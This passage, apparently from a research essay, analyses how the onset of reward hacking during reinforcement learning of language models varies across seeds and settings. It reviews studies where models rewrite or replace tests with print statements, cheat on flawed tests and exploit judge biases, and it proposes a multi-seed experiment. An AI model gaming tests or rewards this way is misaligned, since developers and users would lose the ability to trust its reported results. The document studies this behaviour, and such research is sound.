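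**Initialization.** Reinforcement learning usually starts from a fixed, already trained model, but low-rank adapters add new pairs of matrices. The standard method starts one matrix of each pair with random values and the other with zeros. The model's initial answers, and therefore p₀, are the same for every seed, but the first updates have different effects, so h can differ. If h varied by 10% between seeds, onset would vary by about 10% at any batch size. In the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, the initial fine-tuning also differed between seeds, so p₀ varied too.

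**Hardware and software.** A graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order on each run, which changes the rounding. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), a small study of reward hacking in a simulated environment, warns that its software libraries can produce different results even with a fixed seed. In a language model, a rounding difference can change one sampled token, after which the rest of the answer and all later updates may also differ. The resulting variation would mostly be about as large as ordinary sampling noise, because the repeated run in effect draws new rollouts.

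Varying the batch size B helps separate these sources. Sampling noise contributes a relative variance proportional to h/B, while differences in h between seeds contribute an amount that doesn't depend on B. If larger batches stopped reducing the spread, the remaining spread would have to come from something other than the sampling of rollouts.

### Other studies with several seeds

If hacking is already common before training, the formulas predict little variation between seeds, and two studies are consistent with this. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on programming problems and let them rewrite the tests. The models tried this in many rollouts from the first step, but their own code usually failed the new tests. They then mostly attempted honest solutions until about step 25, when they returned to rewriting tests and began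 to replace them with simple print statements. All five seeds of both models went through these phases.

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), hacks rose from an average of 56% of answers before training to 98% afterwards across five seeds. Hacking increased in all five runs, although each used only 320 rollouts in total. It was already past the 50% threshold before training, so these runs have no onset to compare.

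Outcomes varied much more in an experiment from *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which trained Qwen3.5-4B on short programming tasks. The model could see one test, and the reward depended only on that test and a small penalty for long code. After 120 steps, seven of ten seeds were hacking, and two had collapsed and passed almost nothing. The paper classifies the remaining seed as honest, though it passed the visible test on only 8% of problems and never passed all the tests.

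These runs used 8 rollouts per problem. The paper's main experiments used one problem per step, and if these runs did too, B was 8. At the same h, the relative spread would then be four times that of a batch of 128. The two collapses may have a different cause. When all eight rollouts fail, their rewards differ only by the length penalty, and dividing by the standard deviation turns these tiny differences into full-sized advantages for shorter answers.

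Jiang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on a set of problems that included some with incorrect tests, using a penalty based on a cheating detector. Without the penalty, about 82% of the solutions that passed the tests were cheats, compared with only a few percent under a strong penalty. With one intermediate penalty, the average late in training was 51% over six seeds, with a 95% confidence interval from 18% to 84%. This implies a standard deviation of about 40 percentage points between runs, so some runs must have cheated on most solutions and others on few.

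At this penalty, a cheat that passed the tests earned about 0.33, an honest solution that passed earned 0.93, and a failure earned −0.13. Selection therefore favours cheating while the model mostly fails and opposes it once honest solutions are common. Small early differences between seeds can then determine which behaviour becomes established. An onset formula based on a constant Δ doesn't apply here, but sampling noise could still cause the early differences.

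Some runs never reach onset. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four models on synthetic documents that described loopholes, then ran reinforcement learning with two seeds per model. Both Olmo models learned to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did. Whether hacking appeared therefore varied more between model families than between seeds. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for loopholes. In the published example run, the measure of hacking rose five times more slowly than the reward.

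#### Differences between settings

There is more data on how onset varies between settings than between seeds. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a judge model an artificial preference, such as one for certain words or for answers that praise themselves. In the six settings where hacking emerged, onset ranged from step 68 to step 478. Hacking tended to start earlier when the preferred feature already accompanied good answers.

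Studies that define onset differently could report different onsets for the same run. Wang and colleagues require the gap between the biased and unbiased scores and the share of high-scoring answers with the rewarded feature to each pass a threshold. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds for each run. In most settings, the choice moved onset by fewer than 50 steps, but in one it moved onset from step 301 to step 443.

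Without repeated seeds, it is hard to know which differences between settings are real. Prime Intellect, for example, rewarded a model for using the word "silver" and found that its use took off at step 64 with no system prompt, but at step 41 when the prompt told the model not to write about metals. The company suggests that mentioning metals made the word more likely.

Two pairs of Prime Intellect's runs are nearly repeats. One pair took 47 and 51 steps, and the other consists of the run without a system prompt and a similar earlier run that took 58 steps. These pairs suggest a relative spread of 6% to 7%, which would make the gap of 23 steps about four times the standard deviation expected for the difference between two runs. But if the spread were 45%, as in the SimHack data, the gap would be less than one standard deviation. The result was similar for a 3-billion-parameter model, at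 66 and 53 steps, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

### A decisive experiment

A clear test of genetic drift needs many runs from one starting model, with the batch size B and the effective step h varied separately. Plain gradient descent is better for this than Adam, because h then doesn't depend on B. Each batch should produce only one update, and larger batches should contain more prompts, not more rollouts per prompt, so that the advantages stay the same.

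With p₀ = 0.16% and Δ = v = 1, the birth process predicts:

| B | h | Mean onset | Standard deviation | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.05 | 131 | 11 | 8% |
| 512 | 0.05 | 129 | 5 | 4% |
| 512 | 0.20 | 33 | 2.6 | 8% |

The key prediction is that the relative spread halves in the second row and returns to its original value in the third. The same prediction holds under a softmax update, where the relative spread is proportional to √(η/B), although the onsets would be much later. If instead the seeds differ mainly in h, all three rows should have about the same relative spread.

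If onsets are normally distributed, a standard test would detect a halving of the standard deviation about 95% of the time with 30 seeds per row, but only about half the time with ten. Prime Intellect reports that one of its 100-step runs cost $0.64. At the same price per rollout, 90 runs, each lasting about twice its predicted onset, would cost roughly $300.

A second comparison would change p₀ tenfold to distinguish the natural-gradient and softmax predictions. Researchers can raise p₀ by including examples of the exploit in an initial round of fine-tuning, and should then start all seeds from the same fine-tuned model. Lyu and colleagues cite *Countdown-Code* (2026) as finding that having the exploit in about 1% of the fine-tuning examples is enough for the behaviour to reappear during reinforcement learning.

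Measuring a p₀ of 0.16% to within 10% takes about 62,500 sampled answers. For much rarer exploits, EleutherAI describes an importance sampling method that needs fewer samples. The researchers start the model's answer with reasoning that leads towards the exploit, count how often the model goes on to use it, and correct for how unlikely the model was to begin that way.

To separate the sources of variation, one set of runs should change only the seed for sampling rollouts, another only the prompt order, and a third only the initial adapter values. Running the same seed several times would measure the variation due to hardware and software.

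Defining onset as the first batch in which at least half of the rollouts are exploits can place it several steps too early. With B = 128, the measured share has a standard error of 4.4 percentage points near one half. At h = 0.05, the true share rises by only 1.25 points per step there, so sampling noise can push a batch over the threshold early. Smaller batches are noisier and would cross even earlier, which could look like an effect of genetic drift. Fitting a smooth curve to each run and using the point where it crosses one half would reduce this problem. Runs that end before onset should count as "later than the final step", because treating the final step as their onset makes the spread look smaller than it is.
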